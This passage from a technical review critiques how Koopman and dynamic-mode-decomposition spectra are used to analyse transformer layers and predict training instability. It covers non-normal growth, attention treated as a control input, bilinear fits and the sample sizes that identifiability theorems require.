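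A high share of eigenvalues near 1 isn't a reliable warning either. Fixup and ReZero initialize a network so that each layer at first adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Nearly all the eigenvalues are then close to 1, yet training is often stable. The Tokyo group acknowledges this and argues that the spectrum is uninformative until the layers begin to change the state. The score is also poorly calibrated as a probability, differing from the observed frequencies by 28 percentage points on average.

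The group applied the same analysis to trained models, including GPT-2 and LLaMA-2-7B. In LLaMA-2-7B, the share of eigenvalues near 1 fell from 0.74 in the early layers to 0.61 in the late ones. These figures rest on very little data. Each run used 32 prompts of at most 64 tokens, but only four or eight of the prompts were distinct. That gives at most 512 distinct states for a residual stream with 4,096 entries.

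The strongest evidence in *Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* comes from changing the spectrum during training. The Tokyo group added a two-term penalty to the loss. One term discourages eigenvalues above 1.05, and the other moves the share of eigenvalues near 1 towards a target between 0.3 and 0.5. They tested it on networks without normalisation at high learning rates, and compared it with penalties that do not involve eigenvalues but add about as much computing time.

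| Penalty | Diverged, out of 24 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Random penalty on the size of the residuals | 13 |
| Variance of the activations | 12 |
| Jacobian | 11 |
| Eigenvalues near 1 only | 10 |
| Eigenvalues above 1.05 only | 8 |
| Both eigenvalue terms | 3 |

The full penalty clearly helps, and it helps more than any of the simpler, generic methods tested. The best alternative that didn't use eigenvalues was an optimiser called sharpness-aware minimisation, but 8 of 24 runs still diverged with it, and it roughly doubled the computation needed for training.

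The result supports their explanation less strongly, though. If a large share of eigenvalues near 1 makes training fail, the term that reduces that share should produce most of the improvement. But by itself, that term did barely better than the Jacobian penalty. The term for eigenvalues above 1.05 helped slightly more, even though the failing networks in the first experiment had fewer of those eigenvalues than any other group.

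The benefit is less certain for ordinary language models, which have normalisation and diverge less often. Across three model sizes trained on Wikipedia and web text, the full penalty reduced diverged runs from 11 of 72 to 3 of 72. For a model with 350 million parameters trained on synthetic text, they fell from 6 of 24 to 3 of 24, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

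## What does an eigenvalue mean when every layer is a different map?

An eigenvalue describes what happens when the same map is applied repeatedly, but a transformer applies each of its maps only once. One layer may scale one of its modes by 0.9, but the next layer has different modes, and the result is usually a mixture of several of them. An eigenvalue near 1 is therefore weak evidence that later layers will preserve the same information.

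### Eigenvalues across two layers

Two small matrices show how wrong the usual reading can be:

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 10 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 10 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first takes $(x, y)$ to $(10y, 0)$, and the second takes $(x, y)$ to $(0, 10x)$. Applying either matrix twice turns every vector into zero, so both have only zero eigenvalues. But applying one after the other gives

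$$A_2 A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 100 \end{pmatrix}$$

The state $(0, 1)$ becomes $(10, 0)$ and then $(0, 100)$. Two layers that seem to destroy everything together multiply one direction by 100.

Individual layers can also have large eigenvalues when their composition amplifies nothing. Suppose one layer multiplies the first coordinate by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Both layers have eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, but together they leave the state unchanged. Comparing their spectra would not show that they amplify different directions.

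Eigenvalues can be multiplied across layers if the layers share eigenvectors. If $v$ is a mode of every layer, with eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_L$, the stack multiplies it by $\lambda_1 \lambda_2 \cdots \lambda_L$. A claim that a mode persists therefore requires evidence that neighbouring layers have similar modes. Dhor and Chen compare only the eigenvalues of neighbouring layers.

One of their theorems also assumes a single repeated matrix. It says that a change $\delta$ at layer $\ell_0$ has this effect at a later layer $\ell$:

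$$A^{\ell - \ell_0}\,\delta = \sum_k \lambda_k^{\ell - \ell_0}\,\Pi_k\,\delta$$

Here $\Pi_k$ is the projector that extracts the part belonging to mode $k$, and each mode grows or shrinks independently of the others. But Dhor and Chen fit a separate matrix to each layer, so the power should be a product, $A_{\ell-1} \cdots A_{\ell_0}\,\delta$, where a change in a single mode at one layer generally spreads over several modes at the next.

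*Residual Koopman Spectral Profiling for Predicting and Preventing Transformer Training Instability* allows a different matrix at each layer. One of its results multiplies the layers' average gains in squared length, assuming that each layer's eigenvectors are perpendicular and that the states entering it are spread equally in all directions. In the example with eigenvalues 10 and 0.1, each layer has an average gain of about 50, so the formula predicts a gain of 2,500. The true gain is 1, because the second layer shrinks the states along the axis where the first layer stretched them. Activations in real networks also vary much more in some directions than others, so the assumption of equal spread is unlikely to hold.

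### Short-lived growth and singular values

Even for a single repeated map, eigenvalues describe only the long run. Consider

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, so every state eventually shrinks to zero. But a state that starts at $(0, 1)$ first grows a great deal:

| Applications of $A$ | Length of the state |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 |
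| 3 | 15.1 |
| 12 | 7.1 |
| 30 | 1.1 |
| 31 | 0.95 |

A network with 12 such layers would end with the state seven times as long as it started.

The growth occurs because the two modes, $(1, 0)$ and $(25, -1)$, are only about 2 degrees apart. The starting state is 25 times the first mode minus the second, so it is the difference of two long vectors that almost cancel. After one step, the first vector has shrunk by a tenth and the second by half, so they cancel less and the state is much longer.

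A matrix without a set of perpendicular eigenvectors is called non-normal. One measure of non-normality is the condition number of the matrix whose columns are the eigenvectors, each scaled to length 1. This number is 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and about 50 in this example. Dhor and Chen report 78.7 for GPT-2 small, 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B and 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but their table of convergence results lists 236.5, 130.0 and 53.2 for the same models. The individual values are therefore uncertain, though all are far above 1.

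A large condition number makes short-lived growth possible but does not guarantee it. If no eigenvalue exceeds 1 in magnitude, the state can never grow by a factor larger than the condition number.

The Tokyo group use the condition number to bound how much a layer changes the squared length of a random vector on average. Suppose that 74 per cent of a layer's eigenvalues, the group's average for the early layers of LLaMA-2-7B, have magnitudes between 0.90 and 1.05, and none is larger. If the eigenvectors are perpendicular, the layer multiplies the squared length by between 0.60 and 1.10 on average. With a condition number of 8.2, also the group's average for those layers, the upper limit rises to 74. Their formula lowers the lower limit too, but it doesn't need to, because a standard result called Schur's inequality keeps that limit at 0.60 for any matrix with these eigenvalues. A layer's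 average amplification can therefore be much larger than its eigenvalues alone would indicate, but not smaller.

Singular values measure the effect of a single step. The largest is the greatest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. It is 10 for $A_1$ and about 10 for the non-normal example, so it shows growth that the eigenvalues do not. Each singular value has an input direction and an output direction, which can differ.

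Singular values have disadvantages too. They depend on how one measures length, so whitening changes them. Multiplying them across layers also doesn't generally give the singular values of the combined map. For example, $A_1$ stretches one direction tenfold, but applying it twice gives zero. To study several layers, one can compute the singular values of the product of their matrices, or fit one matrix directly from an early layer to a late one.

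### Why both sides need the same coordinates

The equation $Av = \lambda v$ compares a layer's output with its input, so it makes sense only if both use the same coordinates. Suppose a layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, which gives it eigenvalues of 2 and 0.5. If we swap the labels of the two output coordinates, the matrix becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

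Its eigenvalues are 1 and −1, although the layer still does exactly the same thing.

Changing the input coordinates by $T$ and the output coordinates by $S$ turns $A$ into $S A T^{-1}$. If $S = T$, the eigenvalues stay the same. If we can choose $S$ and $T$ separately, setting $S = T A^{-1}$ turns any invertible $A$ into the identity matrix, whose eigenvalues are all 1.

In a network without residual connections, the coordinates of each layer are arbitrary. We can renumber the units in a hidden layer and rearrange the next layer's weights to match, and the network's output won't change. For example, the digit classifier that Sugishita and colleagues studied has 20 units in every hidden layer, so a matrix from one hidden layer to the next would be square and have eigenvalues, but those eigenvalues would depend on how the units were numbered. If the layers have different widths, the matrix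 isn't square and has no eigenvalues. It still has singular values, and renumbering doesn't change them.

The layers of a transformer share coordinates because each one adds its output to the residual stream entry by entry. Changing the coordinates after a layer without making the same change before it would break this addition. A direction can still change meaning between layers, because a later layer can overwrite its contents and use it for something else.

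Whitening each side of a layer separately would discard these shared coordinates. Dhor and Chen define one dictionary for both sides and treat whitening as a change of basis, which implies that they apply the same transformation to both sides. They don't specify which layer's data they compute it from. Kayal and Dashti also use a common transformation.

### How much the layers differ

The objection would be less serious if all the layers had similar matrices. Dhor and Chen tested this in two ways. First, they compared the eigenvalues of adjacent layers, using as a baseline the split-half distance, which is the gap between two fits of the same layer on separate halves of the data. Then they fitted one pooled matrix to transitions from all the analysed layers and compared its errors on held-out transitions with the errors of the separate layer fits.

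| Model | Median gap between adjacent layers, in split-half distances | Error with separate fits | Error with a pooled fit | Increase in error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.22 | 0.263 | 0.433 | 65% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 11.97 | 0.326 | 0.417 | 28% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 6.12 | 0.244 | 0.291 | 19% |

Dhor and Chen describe the pooled fit as 39, 22 and 16 per cent worse, dividing the increase in error by the pooled error. The figures in the table are larger because they divide the increase by the error of the separate fits, as is usual.

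The held-out errors are good evidence that layers differ in ways that matter for prediction. The gaps between eigenvalues are harder to interpret, because GPT-2 small has the smallest gap but loses the most from pooling. One possible reason is that the split-half distance differs between models, so a large multiple of it can reflect a precise measurement rather than a large change.

The split-half distance also accounts only for sampling error. If each layer has its own dictionary, some of the gap may come from differences between the dictionaries. Dhor and Chen found a similar problem when they compared whole models, where copies of Pythia-160M that differed only in their random starting weights were always at least 4.64 split-half distances apart. So a gap of three or six split-half distances doesn't show that two layers do very different things.

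"Adjacent" may also mean adjacent among the recorded layers. The main analysis uses three depths per model, which are about three layers apart in GPT-2 small and nine in Qwen3-8B-Base. Consecutive layers could be more alike than the table suggests.

Kayal and Dashti's single operator, which they fit to all layers at once, can have an eigenvalue that doesn't describe any of them. Suppose one layer doubles a number and the next halves it, so the state goes from 1 to 2 and back to 1. The multiplier that best fits both steps is

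$$\frac{1 \times 2 + 2 \times 1}{1^2 + 2^2} = 0.8$$

This suggests that 36 per cent of the state disappears over two layers, when in fact nothing is lost.

Pooling can also reveal growth that the individual layers' eigenvalues don't show. If $A_1$ is followed by $A_2$ and the initial states are spread equally in all directions, the pooled matrix has eigenvalues of about 9.95 and −9.95. Applying it twice multiplies the state by about 99, close to the true factor of 100 for $(0, 1)$. But it also predicts this growth for $(1, 0)$, which the first layer maps to zero.

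These problems matter less for Kayal and Dashti's topic fingerprints, which don't use the eigenvalues. But a pooled matrix doesn't show what any particular layer does to a mode, or how much of the mode reaches the output. Separate fits can describe each layer, but they don't give a single set of modes for the whole network.

Kayal and Dashti's suggestion of fitting one operator to each block of layers is a sensible compromise. It would work best where several consecutive layers do nearly the same thing. Vision transformers, at least, may have such stretches, since Jacobs, Fel and colleagues replaced all the layers of one with two repeated blocks and kept most of its accuracy.

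### What the eigenvalues of one layer can show

One argument for separate fits is that a layer, a dictionary and a collection of texts together determine a best linear fit, and so a definite set of eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen's proof that their estimates converge applies to one layer at a time, so it doesn't require the layers to be alike. One can check whether a mode persists by computing its eigenfunction at each later layer on real text, instead of raising its eigenvalue to a power.

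The choice of texts matters because a nonlinear layer can have different best linear fits in different regions of state space. The states also move as they pass through the network. Across the analysed layers, the norm of the residual stream grows by a factor of 1.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 4.4 in Qwen3-8B-Base, about the same as in GPT-2 small. Dhor and Chen therefore define each layer's fit relative to the states at that layer.

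When Dhor and Chen added the logarithm of the state's length to the dictionary, each model had an eigenvalue close to its measured growth per layer. They call this a prediction that could have failed. But growth by a constant factor gives the logarithm an eigenvalue of 1, whatever the factor. If the logarithm did have the eigenvalue of 1.137 found in GPT-2 small, longer states would grow by a larger factor than shorter ones. If one state were twice as long as another, it would be about 2.2 times as long after the next layer. The average growth that Dhor and Chen measured is a different quantity.

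The growing mode may instead come from the ordinary coordinates, which were already in the dictionary. If a layer multiplies the whole state by $g$, each coordinate is an eigenfunction with eigenvalue $g$. Fitting the model without the logarithm would show whether the mode still appears, but Dhor and Chen don't report this comparison.

The agreement is also less impressive when we look at growth rates. The method ranks the models correctly, but for Gemma-2-2B it implies growth of 10.7 per cent per layer, while the measured rate is 7.7 per cent.

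A growth rate that is accurate for one layer can be very misleading for the whole network. In Qwen3-8B-Base, about 17 layers separate the first and last of the three main depths. If the state grew by the fitted factor of 1.291 at every layer, it would become about 77 times longer over that distance, but the measured factor is 4.4. If 1.291 is right for the layer where Dhor and Chen fitted it, growth must be much slower in most of the others.

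### Networks that repeat their layers

Eigenvalues are easier to interpret in a network that reuses its weights, like the recurrent networks that Naiman and Azencot studied. Recurrent-depth (or looped) transformers apply the same layer or block of layers many times, so raising an eigenvalue to a power can also make sense along depth.

Lai, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Forecasting*, found an exact link between one such network and DMD. The network receives a series of past states from a dynamical system and has to predict the next one. It repeats a single layer of linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the usual softmax step. They show that each repetition is equivalent to one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem that DMD solves. If the columns of $P$ are the past states and the columns of $Q$ are the states that followed them, the step is

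$$M_{k+1} = M_k - \eta\,(M_k P - Q)\,P^\top$$

Here $M_k$ is the estimate of the system's rule after $k$ repetitions, and $\eta$ is the step size. The network updates its predictions rather than storing $M_k$, but the result is the same. When Lai and colleagues tested the network on linear systems it had not seen in training, the estimated eigenvalues became more accurate with more repetitions.

Those eigenvalues describe the system the network is forecasting, not the network itself. But the update is also a repeated linear map, apart from a constant term, so it has its own eigenvalues, $1 - \eta s_i^2$, where $s_i$ is a singular value of $P$. They determine how fast the error in the estimate shrinks in different directions. If one of them is 0.9, about 3 per cent of the error in the corresponding direction remains after 32 repetitions, since $0.9^{32} \approx 0.03$. Raising the eigenvalue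 to a power is valid here because every repetition uses the same weights and past states.

This is only limited evidence that Koopman analysis would work better on looped language models. The exact result is for linear attention, and the eigenvalues change whenever the input does. Looped language models contain nonlinear blocks, and later repetitions may act on states very different from those at the start, so one matrix might still fit poorly. One could test this by fitting a separate matrix to each repetition and comparing them. Any differences beyond sampling error would have to come from the states or the dictionary, because the weights are the same each time.

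## Can attention be treated as an outside input?

In control engineering, someone usually chooses the input independently of the state. A health agency, for instance, can vaccinate people on a schedule that does not depend on this week's case count. Attention computes its write partly from the state, so calling the write an input is a modelling choice.

The eigenvalues depend on which parts of the network are counted as inputs. Dhor and Chen mention an extreme variant that treats the MLP block's output as a second control input. The next state is then exactly the present state plus the two inputs, so for the coordinates of the stream $A$ is the identity matrix and every eigenvalue is 1, even though the network itself has not changed.

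### Where the attention write comes from

In the language models that Dhor and Chen study, attention at one position draws only on that position and all earlier ones. It computes a vector from the residual stream at each of these positions and adds a weighted combination of the vectors to the stream at the current position. The weights depend on how well the stream at the current position matches the stream at each of these positions.

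The present state therefore affects the write both by setting the weights and by supplying one of the vectors. At the first position in a text, there are no other vectors, so the write depends only on the present state.

The vectors from earlier positions, however, do come from outside. No position draws on later ones, so changing the state at position 50 can't alter anything at positions 1 to 49, in any layer. This is a good reason to call these vectors inputs. Dhor and Chen argue similarly that the other positions follow their own trajectories, so their influence reaches the position under study from outside. But the control input in Dhor and Chen's fits is the finished write, which combines that influence with the effect of the present state.

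The review by Brunton and colleagues explains that Koopman theory easily handles two extreme kinds of input. If the input is constant, each input value gives a separate operator. If a feedback rule computes the input from the state, $u = D(x)$, substituting the rule into the dynamics gives $F(x, D(x))$, a system with no input. The attention write falls between these two cases.

### How closely the write follows the state

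Under pure feedback, the data can't separate the effect of the state from that of the input. In the one-number example, $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2\,(x + u)$, when $u = 0.5x$ the data determine only that $A + 0.5B = 1.8$.

Proctor and colleagues give an example in which extra knowledge solves this problem. One coordinate would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step, but a controller subtracts its current value at each step, so the recorded values halve. Plain DMD would give an eigenvalue of 0.5. They recover the true 1.5 because they supply $B$. If the method also had to estimate $B$, the data would determine only that $A - B = 0.5$, and the pseudo-inverse would give $A = 0.25$.

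We know something similar about a transformer. The layer adds $u$ to $x$ before the MLP block acts, so the two affect the next state only through their sum. In the one-number example this means $A = B$, so $1.5A = 1.8$ and $A = 1.2$, which is correct. EDMDc doesn't use this fact, but one could use it by fitting the step from $\Psi(x+u)$ to $\Psi(x_{\text{next}})$, which needs no control term. The resulting modes would describe only the MLP half of the layer, and following a state through several layers would still require a model of attention.

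Real attention writes depend on the state much less than in these examples, although Dhor and Chen found a strong dependence in some directions. They measured it at the middle layer of each model:

| Model | Largest canonical correlation between state and write | Share of the write explained by the state | Shift in the eigenvalues after residualising, in split-half distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.82 | 8% | 6.8 |
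| Gemma-2-2B | 0.96 | 22% | 9.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 0.95 | 16% | 5.2 |

A canonical correlation of 0.96 means that the observables explain 92 per cent of the variance in some weighted sum of the write's entries. They explain only 22 per cent of the variance in the whole write. The true dependence is probably stronger than these figures suggest, because attention uses the full residual stream, while the regression uses only a short list of observables.

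These correlations make the estimates noisier, but a larger sample can make up for that. At 0.96, the standard error in the worst-affected direction is about 3.6 times what it would be without correlation. A bigger problem is that Dhor and Chen's theorems assume the observables and the control are uncorrelated. The fit would still give the right $A$ if the linear model were exact, but the model is only approximate, so the correlation can change which matrix fits best, however much data one has.

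### Two fits and the questions they answer

Dhor and Chen also tried removing the part of the write that the state explains, which is called residualising. They predict $u$ from the observables by linear regression, giving $u \approx C\,\Psi(x)$, and use only the remainder as the control. The algebra is short:

$$A\,\Psi(x) + B\,u = (A + BC)\,\Psi(x) + B\,\big(u - C\,\Psi(x)\big)$$

Both sides give the same prediction, but the matrix multiplying the observables is now $A + BC$, which is the matrix we get by fitting without attention. The shifts in the last column of the table are therefore also the shifts we would see if we replaced EDMDc with extended DMD without control.

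Dhor and Chen report the shifts only as multiples of the split-half distance. In another of their experiments, with about 100,000 samples per model, that distance ranged from 0.0073 to 0.0412. If it was similar here, the eigenvalues moved by about 0.04 to 0.37. A shift of 0.04 would hardly matter for most interpretations, but a shift of 0.37 could turn a decaying mode into a growing one.

$A$ describes the effect of changing the state while the attention write stays the same, and $A + BC$ describes which state usually comes next when attention behaves normally. Neither matrix reliably predicts what would happen if someone changed the state and let attention respond. $A + BC$ doesn't because $C$ records a correlation between the state and the write, which can exist even if the state doesn't cause the write. In a French text, for example, the state at one position probably contains information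 about French, and so do the vectors that earlier positions supply, so the state predicts a French-related write. But adding "French" to the state at one position of an English text would leave the earlier positions unchanged, so attention would have no French text to draw on.

The main argument for a control term is that without one, $A$ absorbs some of the influence of other tokens. The layer could then seem to preserve a mode when attention is actually resupplying the same information from earlier in the text. Dhor and Chen use the version with the full write as their main one, but they call the choice the sharpest open modelling question in their framework and list it first among their limitations.

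### What the additive form leaves out

In a model with the term $Bu$, attention's output $u$ shifts the observables by an amount that doesn't depend on the state $x$. But the MLP block is nonlinear and acts on $x + u$, so the effect of $u$ depends on the $x$ it is added to.

This creates a difficulty in the theory as well. Dhor and Chen call a dictionary invariant if, for every fixed write $u$, the next value of each observable is a weighted sum of the present values. There is then a matrix $A_u$ for each write, with $\Psi(F(x,u)) = A_u\,\Psi(x)$. They also define the fitted model by $\Psi(F(x,u)) = A\,\Psi(x) + Bu$, with the same $A$ and $B$ for all writes. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

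$$(A_u - A)\,\Psi(x) = B\,u \qquad \text{for all } x$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on $x$. If it is non-zero for some write, then some weighted sum of the dictionary's observables must equal the same non-zero constant in every state. Dhor and Chen describe a dictionary of principal coordinates and cosines, with no constant. Even the rule $x_{\text{next}} = 1.2\,(x + u)$ fails their definition if the dictionary contains only $x$, because $1.2x + 1.2u$ isn't a multiple of $x$.

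Adding the constant 1 to the dictionary fixes that case. It also adds an eigenvalue of exactly 1, which gives no information about the network because a constant stays constant under any dynamics.

The constant isn't enough once the dictionary contains nonlinear observables. A dictionary of 1, $x$ and $x^2$ is invariant, because for any fixed $u$ the next value of $x^2$, which is $1.44\,(x + u)^2$, is a weighted sum of the three. But the weight on $x$ changes with $u$, so no fixed $A$ and $B$ can reproduce it. Dhor and Chen's definition wrongly treats the additive form as a consequence of invariance.

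The missing terms do more harm when the state and input are correlated. If $x$ and $u$ are independent and spread symmetrically around zero, least squares gives eigenvalues of 1, 1.2 and 1.44, which are the right values for a layer with its attention write held fixed. If $u$ is instead $0.5x$ plus an independent random part, the eigenvalues become 1, 1.2 and 3.24.

The last of these is $1.8^2$ rather than $1.2^2$. The fit gives the fixed-attention answer for $x$, but for $x^2$ it gives the answer for attention that follows the state. The spectrum therefore mixes the two conventions, and no amount of data would correct it. Dhor and Chen's dictionary also contains nonlinear functions (cosines), and the writes in their work are also correlated with the state, so their fits could mix the conventions in the same way. Their measurements don't show how large the effect is.

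### Bilinear models

Control engineers often use a bilinear model, which includes products of the inputs and the observables. Jackson, Tracy and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition*, fit such models to simulated robots and aircraft:

$$\Psi(x_{\text{next}}) \approx A\,\Psi(x) + B\,u + \sum_i u_i\,C_i\,\Psi(x)$$

Here $u_i$ is the $i$-th entry of the input, and each $C_i$ is a fitted matrix (unrelated to the $C$ used for residualising). With infinitely many observables, this form is exact for control-affine systems, in which the input enters the original equations linearly. A transformer layer isn't control-affine, because the input passes through the MLP block's nonlinear functions.

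In the example with $x^2$, adding the products changes the estimated eigenvalue from 3.24 to 1.08, which is still wrong because the model has no term for $u^2$. When $u^2$ is also included, the fit gives exactly the correct value, 1.44. *Sparse Identification of Nonlinear Dynamics with Control (SINDYc)* (Brunton, Proctor and Kutz, 2016) allows such terms. Its method chooses a few terms from a library that can include functions of the input and products of state and input.

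A bilinear fit would be feasible for a transformer. With 32 observables and 64 control directions, each row has 2,144 coefficients instead of 96, and the largest fit for Qwen3-8B-Base would still have about 50 samples per coefficient. But the matrix acting on the observables becomes $A + \sum_i u_i C_i$, which depends on the write, so every token has its own eigenvalues. This might describe the layer more accurately, but there would no longer be a single spectrum to use as the model's fingerprint.

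### Breaking the correlation by experiment

When feedback determines the input, Brunton, Proctor and Kutz recommend adding random noise or an occasional large kick to it. They tested this on the Lorenz equations, a standard example of chaos, with a controller that responded to the state. After adding noise to the controller's signal, they recovered the correct equations and could predict the system's response to a new, periodic input.

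This would be easier in a transformer than in most physical systems, because researchers can set any activation to any value. They could pair each recorded state with the attention write from another token chosen at random, add the two, and run the MLP block on the result. The states and writes would then be independent, as Dhor and Chen's theorems require, and the example above would give 1.44 even without the extra terms.

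But many of these pairs would never occur in real text. An MLP block may respond to a state about chemistry combined with a write about football differently than it does to its usual inputs, and the best linear fit would partly describe that difference. Dhor and Chen instead rely on varied text, which keeps the pairs realistic but leaves the correlations in place.

### Information that moves between tokens

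All these fits follow one token position at a time. To continue a sentence with a name that appeared earlier, a model has to move information about the name from the earlier position to the current one. In EDMDc, that information arrives through $Bu$. $A$ describes only what happens to the stream at a single position, so none of its modes can represent the transfer. The fit also misses how a change at one position affects later ones.

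Dhor and Chen note that one could treat the streams at all positions as one large state. Attention would then be part of the system, making a control input unnecessary. The size of this state is a serious obstacle, though. For a sequence of 128 tokens, it would have 98,304 entries in GPT-2 small and 524,288 in Qwen3-8B-Base, and each sequence would supply only one sample per layer.

They say they directly measure the effect of leaving out this coupling, but they report only the correlations and eigenvalue shifts in the table above, which all come from fits to single positions. These results show that how the attention write is treated matters, but not how much better a joint model would do. A more manageable test would combine the observables from two positions, such as the current token and the earlier token with the most attention weight, and check whether the joint fit predicts both next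 states better on new text.

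## Would other data or another dictionary give the same modes?

Fitted modes depend on the text sample and the dictionary. More text of the same kind gives similar eigenvalues, which a theorem and some measurements support. Modes are much harder to recover than eigenvalues, and a different dictionary can change both, no matter how much text one uses.

### The identifiability theorem

Dhor and Chen prove that a fixed dictionary of $N$ observables determines a set of eigenvalues that one can estimate to any accuracy, given enough data. With $M$ samples and probability at least $1-\delta$, one can pair the estimated eigenvalues $\hat\lambda_k$ with the true ones so that

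$$\max_k \left|\hat\lambda_k - \lambda_{\pi(k)}\right| \;\le\; \frac{c_1\,\kappa_0 L^2 (1+\lVert A\rVert)}{\eta}\,\sqrt{\frac{N+\log(1/\delta)}{M}}$$

The pairing $\pi$ is needed because eigenvalues have no natural order. The error shrinks as one over the square root of the sample size, so four times as much data halves it. The constant in front depends on the condition number $\kappa_0$ of the eigenvectors, the largest singular value $\lVert A\rVert$, the smallest eigenvalue $\eta$ of the Gram matrix, and $L$, which measures how often extreme values occur. Whitening helps by raising $\eta$.

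The theorem assumes that:

- the dictionary is invariant, and no observable in it is a weighted sum of the others
- the attention writes vary in every direction and are uncorrelated with the observables
- the samples are independent, and extreme values are rare
- $A$ has a full set of eigenvectors, with a condition number of at most $\kappa_0$
- any two eigenvalues are at least a distance $\Delta$ apart.

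Invariance is the strongest assumption. A transformer layer contains no randomness, so if $A\,\Psi(x) + Bu$ gave the next observables exactly, a fit with 32 observables and 64 control directions would recover $A$ perfectly from 96 sufficiently varied samples. In the one-number example, three samples were more than enough. With real activations, the estimates have sampling error only because the model is approximate. More data reduces this error, but the estimates converge to the eigenvalues of the best linear fit, which may differ from those of the Koopman operator.

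### How the proof works

The proof follows the error from the data to the fitted matrix, and from there to its eigenvalues.

The fit depends on two matrices of averages. The Gram matrix $G$ holds the average products of the observables at the current time step, and $C$ holds the average products of the observables at the next step with those at the current one. Standard concentration results for random matrices show that the error in averages over $M$ samples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{M}$.

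The next step is to show that least squares is stable, meaning that small errors in the averages cause only small errors in $A$. When the control is uncorrelated with the observables, $A = CG^{-1}$. If the estimated averages are $\hat C = C + E_C$ and $\hat G = G + E_G$, then

$$\hat C\,\hat G^{-1} - A = (E_C - A\,E_G)\,\hat G^{-1}$$

With enough samples, $\hat G^{-1}$ can stretch a vector by a factor of at most $2/\eta$, so the error in $A$ also shrinks as $1/\sqrt{M}$. In a finite sample, the control is never perfectly uncorrelated with the observables, which adds another error that shrinks at the same rate.

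The last step is spectral perturbation, which bounds how far the eigenvalues can move when the matrix changes slightly. A classical result by Bauer and Fike says that each eigenvalue of the estimated matrix is within $\kappa_0 \lVert \hat A - A \rVert$ of some eigenvalue of $A$. The condition number matters a great deal here, as one can see by changing a single entry of the non-normal matrix from the discussion of short-lived growth:

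$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 10 \\ e & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

With $e = 0$, the eigenvalues are 0.9 and 0.5, and with $e = -0.004$, both are 0.7. With $e = -0.01$, they are $0.7 \pm 0.24i$, so the fit shows a rotation that does not exist. The condition number is about 50, and $50 \times 0.004 = 0.2$, which is how far each eigenvalue moved when $e$ went from 0 to $-0.004$.

Bauer and Fike's result allows two estimated eigenvalues to lie near the same true one. The assumption about $\Delta$ rules this out, because once the errors are smaller than half the gap, each estimate matches a different true eigenvalue. Dhor and Chen also prove a version that does not require a gap, but its bound is $2N-1$ times larger.

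The theorem has a matching lower bound. When the next observables contain Gaussian noise, no method's worst-case error can shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{M}$.

### Eigenvalues are easier to recover than modes

If the method finds any features, they would be modes or their eigenfunctions, not eigenvalues. The theorem covers modes, but its bound for them is $4\kappa_0/\Delta$ times its bound for eigenvalues. Dhor and Chen report $\kappa_0 = 236.5$ and $\Delta = 0.003$ for GPT-2 small, which makes this factor about 315,000.

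The gap matters because a small error can mix two modes whose eigenvalues are close. Suppose two observables evolve separately, with eigenvalues 0.903 and 0.900. The modes are $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. If sampling error puts 0.002 in each off-diagonal entry, the fitted matrix is

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.903 & 0.002 \\ 0.002 & 0.900 \end{pmatrix}$$

The new estimate has eigenvalues 0.904 and 0.899, each only 0.001 from its previous value, but its modes, $(2, 1)$ and $(-1, 2)$, have turned by 27 degrees. If the two observables measured different things, each estimated mode would now mix them.

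In a larger matrix, the plane spanned by the two modes would stay almost the same. Dhor and Chen extend the theorem to this case. If several eigenvalues are close together but far from the rest, one can recover the subspace of their modes even when the individual modes are uncertain. This suggests interpreting those modes as a group, although the group may have no simple meaning.

One direct test found poor agreement between sets of modes selected on independent samples. For each sample, the test used the 16 modes that contributed most to one behaviour of GPT-2 small. The median agreement between the subspaces was 0.290, where identical subspaces would presumably score 1. Some of the disagreement may come from selecting different modes each time, rather than from errors in the modes themselves.

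### How much data the guarantee needs

Dhor and Chen calculate the sample size at which each guarantee begins to hold. For GPT-2 small with 32 observables, this is $1.0 \times 10^7$ samples for the eigenvalues and $6.4 \times 10^{16}$ for the modes. Their largest fit used 399,974 samples, so they would need 25 times as much data for the eigenvalues and about 160 billion times as much for the modes.

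These thresholds contain constants whose values the theorem does not give, and Dhor and Chen say that the main one, $c_0$, is unknown. Setting both $c_0$ and $L$ to about 1 gives the published figures. The proof implies $c_0 = 64c_3^2$, where $c_3$ is the constant from the concentration step. If $c_3$ were 1, the eigenvalue threshold would be $6.4 \times 10^8$.

The theorem guarantees little even when the threshold is reached, and this matters more than the choice of constant. At the eigenvalue threshold, the version without a gap, with the constants from the proof, bounds the error by $(2N-1)/2$. For 32 observables that is 31.5, which is useless for eigenvalues near 1. Guaranteeing an error below 0.1 would take about 100,000 times more data, or $10^{12}$ samples. At the threshold for modes, the error bound is 2, which any two vectors of length 1 satisfy.

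Dhor and Chen present the version without a gap as lowering the sample threshold by nine orders of magnitude, but most of this advantage disappears when useful accuracy is required. By the formula in the original theorem, the version with a gap starts to apply at about $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ samples, where it guarantees an error below 0.0015.

The mode threshold also depends on the closest pair of eigenvalues. A mode whose eigenvalue is 0.1 away from all the others would need about 1,100 times fewer samples than the threshold, but still far more than anyone has used.

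Worst-case bounds like these are often very pessimistic, so they don't show that the actual estimates are bad. The measured split-half distances, at most 0.0412, are small enough to distinguish an eigenvalue of 0.9 from one of 0.5. But they are larger than the smallest gaps, which are about 0.003 in the models' main fits, so the estimates are not accurate enough to distinguish the closest modes.

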